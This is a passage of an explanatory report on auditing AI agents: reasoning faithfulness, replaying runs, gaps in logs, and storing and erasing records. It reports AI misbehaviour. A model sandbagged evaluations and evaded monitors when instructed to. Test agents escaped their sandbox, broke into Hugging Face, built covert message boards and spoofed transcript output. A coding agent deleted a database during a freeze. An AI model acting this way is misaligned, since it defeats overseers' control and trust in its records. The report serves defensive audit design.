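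A firm that runs an open-weight model can keep the model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full chain of thought from the company's open-weight models, which its hosted models do not offer.

A summary is weaker evidence than the original. If it does not mention the credit note, the investigator cannot tell whether the agent's model overlooked the note or the summarising model left it out.

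### Whether the text reflects the decision

Even the full text of the model's reasoning may not show what produced the action. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or inserted errors into it. The model often gave the same answer, which suggests that the answer did not depend on the written steps. In other experiments, models followed a misleading hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

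The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the order. Models also sometimes corrected a mistake internally but left it in the written reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (2026) notes that how closely a model's written reasoning matches its decision depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the test used only one type of hint on exam questions. It also cites work suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible output. If so, the reasoning that providers withhold is better evidence than the output they show.

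Many of these experiments use short questions with planted hints. An agent in a long payment run may depend more on its written steps, so the results may not fully apply to it. They do suggest that reasoning text is more useful for what it mentions than for what it omits. A line such as "no approval on file, paying anyway" gives the firm a strong lead, but a planted instruction may still have caused the payment even if the text never mentions it.

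OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, adds a reason for caution about newer models. It reports that Astra has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that others are less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. According to The Stack, the model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

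These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they do not show that Astra conceals its reasons when it pays invoices. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in the company's alignment tests. OpenAI still concludes that auditing methods have to go beyond the chain of thought.

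A payments firm should probably store any reasoning or summary it receives with a consequential action, if its contract allows, and label it with the model that wrote it. No approval or rule should depend on that text. Storing the material in the agent's context is more important, because the investigator could still read the credit note and the email if the summary were blank.

### Three procedures called replay

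If the reasoning text does not settle the matter, the firm may try to replay the run. People use "replay" for three different procedures.

| Procedure | What the firm does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the sequence | Runs ordinary code over the stored events, including the model's stored replies | What happened according to the records, and whether the final state follows from them | Whether the records are true and complete |
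| Repeat the checks | Applies the rules again to the stored inputs | Whether the payment should have passed the rules then in force | Why the model proposed it |
| Re-run the model | Sends the recorded context to the model again | What the model does with that input now and, over many runs, how often | What caused the original output |

Rebuilding the sequence, as in Nakajima's design, makes no new model calls and should give the same result every time. Repeating a check should also give the same result, provided the firm kept the data and the version of the rule that the check used. If the repeated check rejects a payment that the log marks as allowed, the discrepancy is worth investigating, because it means the gateway made a mistake, somebody changed the record or an input is missing.

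Re-running the model is much less reliable, even with randomness turned off.

### Why the same input can give a different output

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

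In practice, repeating a run often does not reproduce its output, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

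The difference starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removed the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

The order changes because of *batching*, in which a server processes several customers' requests together and chooses a fast way to divide the arithmetic for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. The processor may split the work for a single request and compute (a + b) + (c + d), but with four requests it may add each request's numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The tiny difference between the results occasionally changes which token is most probable. The model's output therefore depends partly on how busy the server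 was, which a customer's log would not normally show.

Fixing the *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices, is not enough to make a run repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls sampling but not the numerical differences that come from batching.

One changed token can affect everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests individually and then again under normal batching. The two outputs for each request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged almost immediately after the first differing token. For an agent, that token might determine whether it pays the invoice or asks a clerk about the credit note.

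### The price of repeatable output

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the order of the arithmetic independent of the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

The change slows the server. In a separate test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds on an ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives the overhead in SGLang as about 34%.

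Making one request repeatable can also slow down others that do not need to be. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together, only one of which had to be repeatable. The whole batch had to use the slower arithmetic, and output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% on larger models.

LLM-42 and CoRun offer faster ways to make runs repeatable. LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, recalculates recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, and corrects any that differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction. A firm could use LLM-42 only for selected tasks, such as those it may later have to audit. CoRun handles each prompt separately, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It processed 15% to 324% more text in a given time than servers with batch-independent arithmetic.

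CoRun's guarantee applies only if the model, settings, hardware and software all stay the same. The firm also has to use repeatable serving for the original run. If the agent paid the invoice on an ordinary server, later runs on a repeatable server can all give the same answer, but that answer may differ from the agent's original one.

Firms that use hosted models may not have access to these methods. Gond and colleagues say that deterministic serving is mostly limited to debugging and verification. On Anthropic's newer models, customers cannot set the temperature to zero, because the service rejects any value other than the default.

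### Retired models and changed surroundings

The model may also be unavailable when someone wants to repeat the run. OpenAI scheduled o3 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 for shutdown on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after the GPT-5 version's date. A US broker must keep an order record for three years, but could lose access to the model behind the trade long before that period ends.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. A customer's fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, but a firm that expects disputes should not count on it. With an open-weight model, the firm can still repeat runs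 after the model is withdrawn if it keeps a copy of the weights and of the software that ran them.

Stored prompts can disappear too. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompt objects, which store developers' prompts on its servers, to shut down on 30 November 2026. If a log contains only the ID of such a prompt, the text may no longer be recoverable, so the record should include the text itself.

Re-running a conversation on a successor model can change the input as well as the weights. On Anthropic's service, only certain models can read another model's encrypted reasoning, and the service drops unreadable blocks without an error. For example, a switch from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses the reasoning from earlier turns, so the re-run would appear to use the same conversation even though the new model received less of it.

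Tools and data change as well. The supplier's web page may have new text, and the account balance will be different. As in a rebuild from stored events, the harness can return the recorded tool results instead of making live calls. But if the model makes a tool call that it did not make in the original run, such as one to fetch the supplier's contract, the harness has no recorded result to return. The investigator then has to stop or supply new information, after which the run no longer repeats the original.

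### What a re-run can prove

If the model pays the cancelled invoice in a re-run, this shows that the recorded context can lead to that payment, but not that it caused the original payment or that the record is complete. If the model instead asks a clerk about the credit note, that does not prove the log false, because the same model could have done either.

Re-runs are more useful for comparisons. Suppose investigators suspect that the sentence "pay in full regardless" in the supplier's email prompted the payment. They run the model 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. If it pays 70 times with the sentence and three times without, that would be good evidence that the sentence makes the payment more likely in that model. The model might still have made the original payment without the sentence. The same method could test whether an engineer's change to a prompt made a bad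 payment more likely.

Such a test needs the same model version and enough runs to separate a real effect from chance. On some of Anthropic's models, changing an earlier message can make the service reject the encrypted reasoning that follows it, so the investigators would have to start each run from the email and let the model generate new reasoning.

### Explanations written afterwards

If the finance director asks the agent "Why did you pay a cancelled invoice?" in the same session, the answer is a new output from a changed context, which now includes the payment, the question and the fact that the invoice was cancelled. The model works mainly from the transcript and any earlier reasoning the harness has passed back. It might reply that it mistook the credit note for one from another order. That explanation is plausible, but an outsider reading the transcript could have made the same guess.

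According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, people tend to take a model's account of its own processing as accurate because it is fluent and plausible. Evaluations of chain of thought check whether the answer is right, not whether the account of how the model reached it is true. An explanation written after the event has a further disadvantage, because the model already has information about the outcome.

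The director's question may still be useful, since the model's explanation could point to a document nobody has checked. The firm should store the explanation as a new event, with its own time, the model version and the wording of the question. If it is logged under the time of the payment, a later reader could easily mistake it for something the model wrote before it paid.

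## Whether the record captures everything that happened

Suppose a firm's agent makes 40 payments in a week and the recorder logs 39 of them. The log's hash chain still verifies, because the missing payment was never recorded and so no entry was removed.

An auditor can check a log's integrity with the log and one trusted hash, but to check its completeness she needs a count from another source, such as the bank's ledger. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fundamental boundary of software-based audit.

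An empty stretch of a log is ambiguous. If the log has no payments for Thursday, the agent may have made none, or the recorder may have been down.

### Ordinary causes

Most gaps do not require an attacker. The examples in the table are invented and concern an agent that pays invoices.

| Cause | Example | What an investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| A route without a recorder | The agent runs a script that contacts the bank directly | No entry for the payment |
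| A shared account | Six agents and two clerks use one bank login | A payment that any of the eight could have made |
| Sampling | The tracing tool keeps one run in ten | Probably nothing, since nine runs in ten are gone |
| Truncation | The log cuts each field at 1,000 characters | The top of the invoice, without the account number at the bottom |
| Content capture switched off | The tool logs each call but not its text | The time of the payment, without the payee or amount |
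| A handover between companies | The agent passes the job to a supplier's agent | The request and the result, but none of the steps between them |
| A provider's hidden systems | The model runs on another company's servers | The prompt and reply, without the raw reasoning or the state of the cache |

Some of these gaps result from choices that are sensible for other purposes. Logging one run in ten, for example, is plenty for measuring how fast an agent works. A firm could log a sample of the runs that only read data and every run that changes something.

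Tracing tools often leave out the text of prompts and calls unless a developer chooses to record it, because the text may contain personal data. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* similarly recommends removing personal data before it reaches the log, since otherwise everyone who reads the log is handling that data. But if a supplier is a sole trader, the bank details that an investigator of a misdirected payment most needs are also personal data. Encrypting those details separately, as the Flight Recorder does, would preserve them while protecting the supplier's privacy.

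Truncation is a particular problem for agents that work from screenshots. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a harness can often fetch the output of a command again, but not a screenshot of an interface that has since changed. Some of these agents keep only text summaries or compressed images of earlier screens. If the agent clicked "Approve", the summary may not show which invoice was on the screen.

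How much a record can omit depends on its use. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that checks which database columns an agent's stored memories came from to decide which ones the agent may retrieve. The system had to record 75–90% of the links between memories and their sources to block the leaks its developers measured. A payments log missing 10% of its entries would be much less useful, because a disputed payment could be among the missing entries.

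### What current products record

A firm's choice of products determines many of these gaps before it writes any code. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, traces from the monitoring standard OpenTelemetry caught fewer than a quarter of the planted faults. OpenTelemetry has conventions for generative AI, but according to Shah and Kathrotia, traces in this format record times, component roles and tool-call identifiers and omit the level of trust the harness assigned to each source, what a summary dropped and how often the agent used an approval. Shah and Kathrotia designed a rival record format. They would also send their own records through OpenTelemetry, however, so a firm could add the missing fields without replacing its tracing system.

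Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, records people's interactions with the company's Copilot assistants, along with administrators' activities. Microsoft says this happens automatically once an organisation turns on auditing. It charges for audit logs of other companies' AI applications by usage, so a firm may not have the same record for every assistant its staff use.

Purview also files AI activity under different record types. It uses "CopilotInteraction" for Microsoft's own assistants, "ConnectedAIAppInteraction" for custom-built or third-party applications that the organisation has deployed and registered, and "AIAppInteraction" for third-party applications it has not deployed. An investigator who searched only for "CopilotInteraction" would miss an agent that the organisation had built, even if Purview had recorded everything the agent did.

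Amazon splits the record between two services, CloudTrail and AgentCore Observability. AWS describes CloudTrail as capturing agents' actions at the level of its API, the interface through which programs request its services. This would cover an agent that deletes a cloud database, but not one that pays a supplier through the supplier's website. AgentCore Observability automatically captures tool calls and reasoning for agents that run on Amazon's AgentCore Runtime. A firm that runs its agent elsewhere has to set up logging of tool calls and reasoning itself.

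AWS also recommends a minimum set of fields for a firm's own logs: the time, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, and the outcome. The agent's reason is the least reliable of these, and the set omits the arguments of the call and the approval behind it. A firm that logged only these fields could record that a payment succeeded and was made because an invoice was due, without recording who received the money.

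OpenAI's audit log for its API records administrative actions such as creating a key, adding a user or changing a usage limit. A firm could use it to find out who created the key an agent used, but would need its own log of prompts and tool calls to learn what the agent did with that key.

### Events that a product failed to log

A product may also fail to record something that customers expect it to. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes returned information from a file when the audit log showed no access to that file. He described the problem in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

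A separate account, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), reports that audit events for Copilot's interactions with files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, could lack details of those files. If so, a company that counted its events would have found none missing. The missing details would have mattered only when someone searched for everyone who had opened a particular file.

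Microsoft fixed the flaw in August. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* reports that Korman went public after Microsoft said it would not tell customers. Customers had good reason to want to know, because fixing the software does not by itself correct old log entries. A firm investigating a leak from that June could have searched the log, found no record of access to the file and wrongly cleared a suspect.

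OpenAI's audit log had a longer gap. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones, and one of them lacked a setting needed to publish audit events. Customers could still create keys and add users, but some of these changes no longer reached the log. A second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught the first, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from customers in February 2026.

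Engineers corrected the setting in just over two hours, but recovering three months of events was much harder. OpenAI could rebuild many of them from other data, but not the field that identified who had made each change, including the user, key and IP address. For some kinds of update, it could recover only the latest one. A customer might therefore be able to see that someone created a key in December, but not who created it.

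Nobody noticed that the log had failed because the changes did not depend on it. If every change had to begin as a log entry, as in the event-sourced designs, the missing setting would have blocked the changes and caused an outage, and customers would probably have complained the same day. An outage may be worth accepting for a payments system, but a company that runs a service for many customers might reasonably prefer a gap in the log.

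OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of event. It is also storing a second record of who made each change, alongside the changed object. A drop alert works when a stream of events stops, but it would not detect one missing payment among 40.

### Incidents that no single log explained

Even an accurate log may record only part of an incident. Bindschaedler and colleagues base their scenario of a deleted database on a real case from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the running software. A database's own log can show the command that deleted the data and the account that issued it. It would not normally show that a freeze was in force, whether anyone had told the agent to observe it, or whether anyone had approved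 an exception. Those facts have to come from the agent's context and the approval records.

In a much larger case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not name its operator.

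According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own agents on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An alert two days later led OpenAI to a test run that was still going, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and that its investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the name of an internal OpenAI server. The companies identified the operator by comparing the parts of the evidence that each held.

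The later reconstructions drew on several records.

| Record | What it contributed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Activity on its own servers | The agents' reasoning and their messages to one another |
| Logs on an outside server that the agents had taken over | About 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face matched with its platform logs | Actions that Hugging Face could not recover |
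| OpenAI's copy of a message board the agents had set up | About 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | Messages sent by other routes |
| OpenAI's transcripts of about 1,300 agents | Tool calls and reasoning | The time of each action, activity lost in resets, and some genuine outputs |

Hugging Face's account of the intrusion depended heavily on logs outside its control. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server while stopping the intrusion. If the agents had deleted those logs first, Hugging Face's account of the four and a half days would have been much less detailed.

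### Who did it, and why

Account names did little to show which agent had done what. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for Artifactory, the internal service from which its agents fetched software packages, so an entry under that credential could have come from any of them. At Hugging Face, the agents used login tokens that real users had accidentally exposed on the internet, so an audit record with a correct user ID would have named someone uninvolved in the intrusion.

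In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) attributed the activity another way, by tracing messages on the board to the transcript steps in which agents wrote them. Wijk and Cotra work at the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it, although OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

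Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the program that scored the test worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's report still describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

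The commands on Hugging Face's servers fit either motive. Wijk and colleagues' view deserves more weight than an inference from the commands alone, because they could also read the agents' reasoning and messages. But OpenAI had the same material, so the disagreement is partly about how to interpret it. The platform logs were good evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face's machines, but much weaker evidence of how many agents there were or what they wanted.

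### How complete the transcripts were

Wijk and colleagues checked how much of the board's activity their transcripts captured. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action behind each one in the transcripts. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's work, partly because resets of the test environment had wiped recent entries, and some ended early. After allowing for these gaps, they estimated that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of activity on the board.

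Most of the transcripts came from a search for the board's name, so an agent that communicated only by another route could be missing from the collection and from the estimate. OpenAI estimated that the copied board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through Artifactory. Agents also passed files through outside services, but scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small share of the total.

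The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it did not have the time or computing power to reconstruct these timestamps. Wijk and colleagues estimated them, so the order of events they give may contain small errors.

Some entries were also false. The agents believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and developed a way to show one command while running another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

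OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may be referring to different logs, but neither explains the apparent conflict. For an auditor, the other report's finding weakens the assumption that a record made by the harness is safe from the agent. A tool result in a transcript is better evidence if the system that received the call has a matching entry.

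The record was also too long for people to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and spent roughly $400,000 in usage credits. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

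Better records would not have solved everything, because one failure was in the response to evidence that was already available. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the break-in began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Its responders linked this to a test run using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.

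OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had a gap because it concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs such as these. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools, and says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI was assessing its own system after the breach, when it already knew what to look for.

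### Keeping credentials in the gateway

A gateway can log every payment only if the agent cannot pay without it. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the bank credentials only in the gateway. If the agent then runs a script that contacts the bank directly, the bank refuses the request. This closes the largest gap in systems such as AEGIS, which miss any call that bypasses their modified library.

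A gateway does not record a payment that an employee makes through the bank's website, and an agent may find other credentials that let it bypass the gateway. The agents in the Hugging Face incident found 14 working user tokens in a single public dataset. The gateway can also log an approved script as one call without recording what the script then does.

The gateway becomes an attractive target. OpenAI's agents were supposed to reach outside software only through controlled services such as Artifactory, much as a payments agent would reach the bank only through its gateway. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and later obtained administrator access to it. The agents' message board was on the same system, so Wijk and colleagues had to consider whether the agents had altered it. They found attempts to edit and delete messages but none that succeeded,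 and thought material changes unlikely. A firm should send its gateway's log to a separate system that accepts new entries from the gateway but does not let it change old ones.

### A separate identity for each agent

If each agent has its own credential, an investigator can tell which of six agents made a payment. A new, short-lived credential for each run would also identify the run. OpenAI removed the shared Artifactory credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had set up a new message board by 8 July.

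An agent's identity in the log shows who made a call but not who asked for it. On the message board, agents assigned work to one another, and some passed it on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with one particular coordinating agent. A log that correctly identified all nine would still have shown them acting independently. The record also needs a link to the request, like the Flight Recorder's delegation field, but an agent that takes instructions through an unofficial channel will not fill in that field.

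Separate identities also help little when one company's system passes a request to another's. If a supplier's software performs every customer's requests under its own account, the bank's log will show only the supplier. The supplier has to send the firm's identifier for the agent with the request, and the bank has to store it.

### Comparison with the receiving system

The bank, the mail server or the company on the other side of a transaction usually keeps its own log. To test for completeness, an auditor should start from that log and look for each event in the agent's record. Looking up each of the agent's recorded payments in the bank's log tests whether the entries are true, but it cannot reveal a payment that the agent's record omits.

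A sample is enough to find a large gap in the log but not a small one. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 payments and 3% of them, or 300, have no entry in the agent's log. A random sample of 100 payments has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of including none of the 300. So even if all 100 sampled payments have entries, a few hundred others may not. A program can compare all 10,000 payments with the log, so there is little reason to sample them. Sampling makes more sense for messages that someone has to read.

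The comparison works only if the two logs are independent. If the harness supplies the entries for both, one fault can remove an event from each. The comparison also requires the other company's cooperation, which OpenAI and Hugging Face both had an incentive to give. And many actions leave the receiver with no record relevant to the dispute. If an agent reads a confidential file and uses it in an email reply to the wrong person, the mail server will have the message but not where its contents came from.

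Shah and Kathrotia leave two related attacks unsolved. An attacker can steer an agent to a route that nobody logs, or flood the recorder with so many events that it starts to lose some. If the missing events reached a system with its own log, comparing that log with the recorder's can expose them afterwards, but it will not recover the context behind them.

### Attested hardware

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that can produce a signed statement of which code it is running. An outsider could compare that statement with a published version of the gateway instead of relying on the operator's word that the recorder was left on. They have not built this, and they acknowledge that someone could steal the signing key or use a channel outside the protected area.

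The statement also doesn't prove that the record is complete. It can show that the gateway ran the published code, but not that the agent had no other route to the bank, so the gateway would still need to hold the only credentials. It can't show that the published code is free of flaws either. When OpenAI restarted its tests on a rebuilt copy of Artifactory on 7 July, such a statement could have confirmed that the server was running genuine software, even though that software still contained the flaw the agents would exploit.

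## Whether the records can be kept

In a hypothetical case, an agent at a property company in Dublin refunds deposits when tenants move out. In March it refunds a former tenant's €1,200 deposit, using bank details from an email. In November she complains that the money never arrived. The audit record shows the amount, the time, the account and a hash of the email, but the company deleted the email after 90 days, so nobody can tell whether the agent copied the account number wrongly or a fraudster sent the email.

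The argument for keeping everything is that, in March, nobody at the company had reason to think this email would matter more than thousands of others.

The arguments for keeping little are cost, privacy and security. A store with every document the agent read would contain tenants' passport scans, their bank details and any passwords that passed through the agent's context, and an intruder could take all of it at once. AWS's list of common logging mistakes includes recording credentials in agents' reasoning traces. It also includes having no retention policy, which leaves a firm with logs that are expensive to store and hard to search.

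### How much storage the records need

Cost is the easiest of these objections to check. At the 524 bytes per record that Shah and Kathrotia measured, a run with 1,000 records produces about half a megabyte. For a company with a million runs a day, the total is:

524 bytes × 1,000 records × 1,000,000 runs = 0.52 terabytes (TB) a day

That comes to 96 TB over six months and 1,150 TB, or 1.15 petabytes (PB), over six years. These records contain mostly hashes, labels and identifiers. The text and images need separate storage, and the table shows how much they could add under invented but plausible assumptions.

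| What the company stores | Per run | Per day | Six months | Six years | Monthly bill after six years (ready access / archive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records only | 0.52 MB | 0.52 TB | 96 TB | 1.15 PB | $23,000 / $1,150 |
| Each piece of text, once | 2 MB | 2 TB | 366 TB | 4.4 PB | $88,000 / $4,400 |
| The full prompt at each of 200 model calls | 40 MB | 40 TB | 7.3 PB | 88 PB | $1.8 million / $88,000 |
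| Screenshots | 500 MB | 500 TB | 92 PB | 1,100 PB | $22 million / $1.1 million |

The bills are based on prices of 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage that a program can read immediately, and a tenth of a cent for an archive that may take hours to return a file. Large cloud providers have listed similar prices for several years, though prices vary by region and contract. The screenshot figure is within Shah and Kathrotia's range of hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers.

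Few companies run agents a million times a day. At a thousand runs a day, every figure in the table is a thousand times smaller, so even keeping the full prompts would cost about $1,800 a month after six years. Cost is therefore a poor reason for most firms to discard text, though it is a better reason to discard screenshots.

The gap between the second and third rows arises because a harness resends most of the conversation at every model call. It can therefore store each piece of text once and list the pieces that made up each prompt. For screenshots, Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only the relevant part of the screen or only what changed since the last image. But a cropped image of the "Approve" button may leave out the name of the tenant at the top of the page.

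The bills exclude backup copies and the search index, which can cost more than the storage. AWS recommends saving money by keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. But someone has to assign each log to a category before any dispute arises, and if the tenant's email appears only in a debugging log, it will be deleted within two weeks.

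### Small records with the content stored elsewhere

Shah and Kathrotia keep a small record of each event and store the full content separately, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues. The property company could then keep its records for six years and the emails for two, or restrict the emails to a few staff. Each record has to identify the content it refers to, usually with an address and a hash, and this arrangement can fail in several ways.

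| Failure | Example | What remains | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the content | A 90-day rule removes the tenant's email | A hash that can confirm a copy from elsewhere | Keep content for as long as the payment it supports can be disputed |
| The link breaks | The company changes storage provider, and its records still have the old addresses | The email, somewhere among millions of files | Name each file by its hash, which stays the same when the file moves |
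| The key is lost | The only administrator with the key leaves | An encrypted file that nobody can open | Keep a second copy of the key and test it |
| The format becomes unreadable | A discontinued tool saved the agent's sessions in its own format | Undamaged data that no current program can open | Save a copy in a common format |

If the tenant has a copy of the deleted email, the company can still hash it and compare the result with the hash in the record. The two match only if the copy is identical to the last byte, and a forwarded email usually isn't.

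The company can also use a hash to repair a broken link, by hashing every file in the new store and looking for a match. This fails if the migration changed the files, for instance by converting scanned letters to text. The company should keep the original bytes, or at least log the conversion as an event with the old and new hashes.

If nothing survives of the content, Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a root published on a blockchain proves only that a log existed.

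### Redaction, and what a hash reveals

AWS says the only reliable time to filter personal data out of a log is before writing it. This matters most for write-once storage, which AWS recommends for compliance logs. If the filter misses a passport number, the company may be unable to delete it for years.

Removing an account number that a company will need later is as permanent a mistake as keeping one it should have removed. But the company loses nothing by always removing passwords, because an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used, not the password itself.

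A company might instead replace the account number with its hash, which can't be reversed directly. An outsider can still find the number by hashing every possible one and checking which hash matches. Irish bank accounts have eight-digit numbers, so at a known branch there are only 100 million possibilities, and a computer that calculates 10 million hashes per second can try them all in 10 seconds. Dates of birth are far easier to recover, because a century contains only about 36,500 days.

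A *keyed hash* mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an outsider without the key cannot test guesses at the original value. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers in audit records. If the company uses one key throughout, the same account always produces the same hash, so a program can still check whether the company has paid that account before. But if a tenant asks the company to erase her data, destroying the shared key would affect every tenant. A separate key for each tenant avoids this problem but makes it harder to notice that two tenants gave the same account.

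The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, addressed these techniques in its final guidelines on blockchains, adopted in July 2026. The EDPB (2026) considers plain hashes generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public blockchain. It prefers keyed hashes, or hashes computed with a long random value called a *salt*, but still treats the resulting hash as personal data. The guidelines apply to an internal audit log only by analogy, because such a log has fewer readers than a public blockchain and is easier to delete. However, guessing the data behind a given hash takes the same amount of computation in both.

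### Deleting data by destroying its key

Once the dispute is over, the tenant may ask the company to erase her data. Deleting her record would break the hash chain. If the company encrypted the email with a key used only for that email, it can destroy the key instead. The record and its hash stay in place and the chain can still be verified, but nobody can read the email. The EDPB describes a comparable result for blockchains, in which a transaction loses its meaning but still helps to verify the others.

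How well this works depends on how the company made its keys. In the Flight Recorder, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the event's key. The company would have to encrypt the other events in the batch, up to 99 of them, under a new key and then destroy the old batch key. The same problem exists with the master key, which produces every batch key. Independent random keys would avoid the problem, but the company would have to store and protect a very large number of them.

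The remaining hash can also expose deleted data. The Flight Recorder's permanent record contains a hash of the unencrypted content. Someone who already knew everything in the payment request except the account number could find it by hashing each of the 100 million possibilities, even after the company had destroyed the key. To prevent this, the company could add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content. The EDPB also describes *cryptographic commitments*, which work similarly. With a suitable scheme, the commitment cannot be used to recover or recognise the data once the data and an accompanying secret value have been deleted.

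The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises organisations to have a recovery plan in case they lose their encryption keys, according to datenschutz notizen's *Understanding the ICO's Encryption Guidance under UK GDPR*. But the company can also use a backup key to recover an email that it told the tenant it had erased. The law firm Cooley reports that the same guidance tells organisations to consider the right to erasure when they decide how long to keep backups. The company should count the email as erased only when the last backup of its key has expired. It also has to find any readable copies, such as a search index or a report exported for an auditor.

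### What data-protection authorities accept

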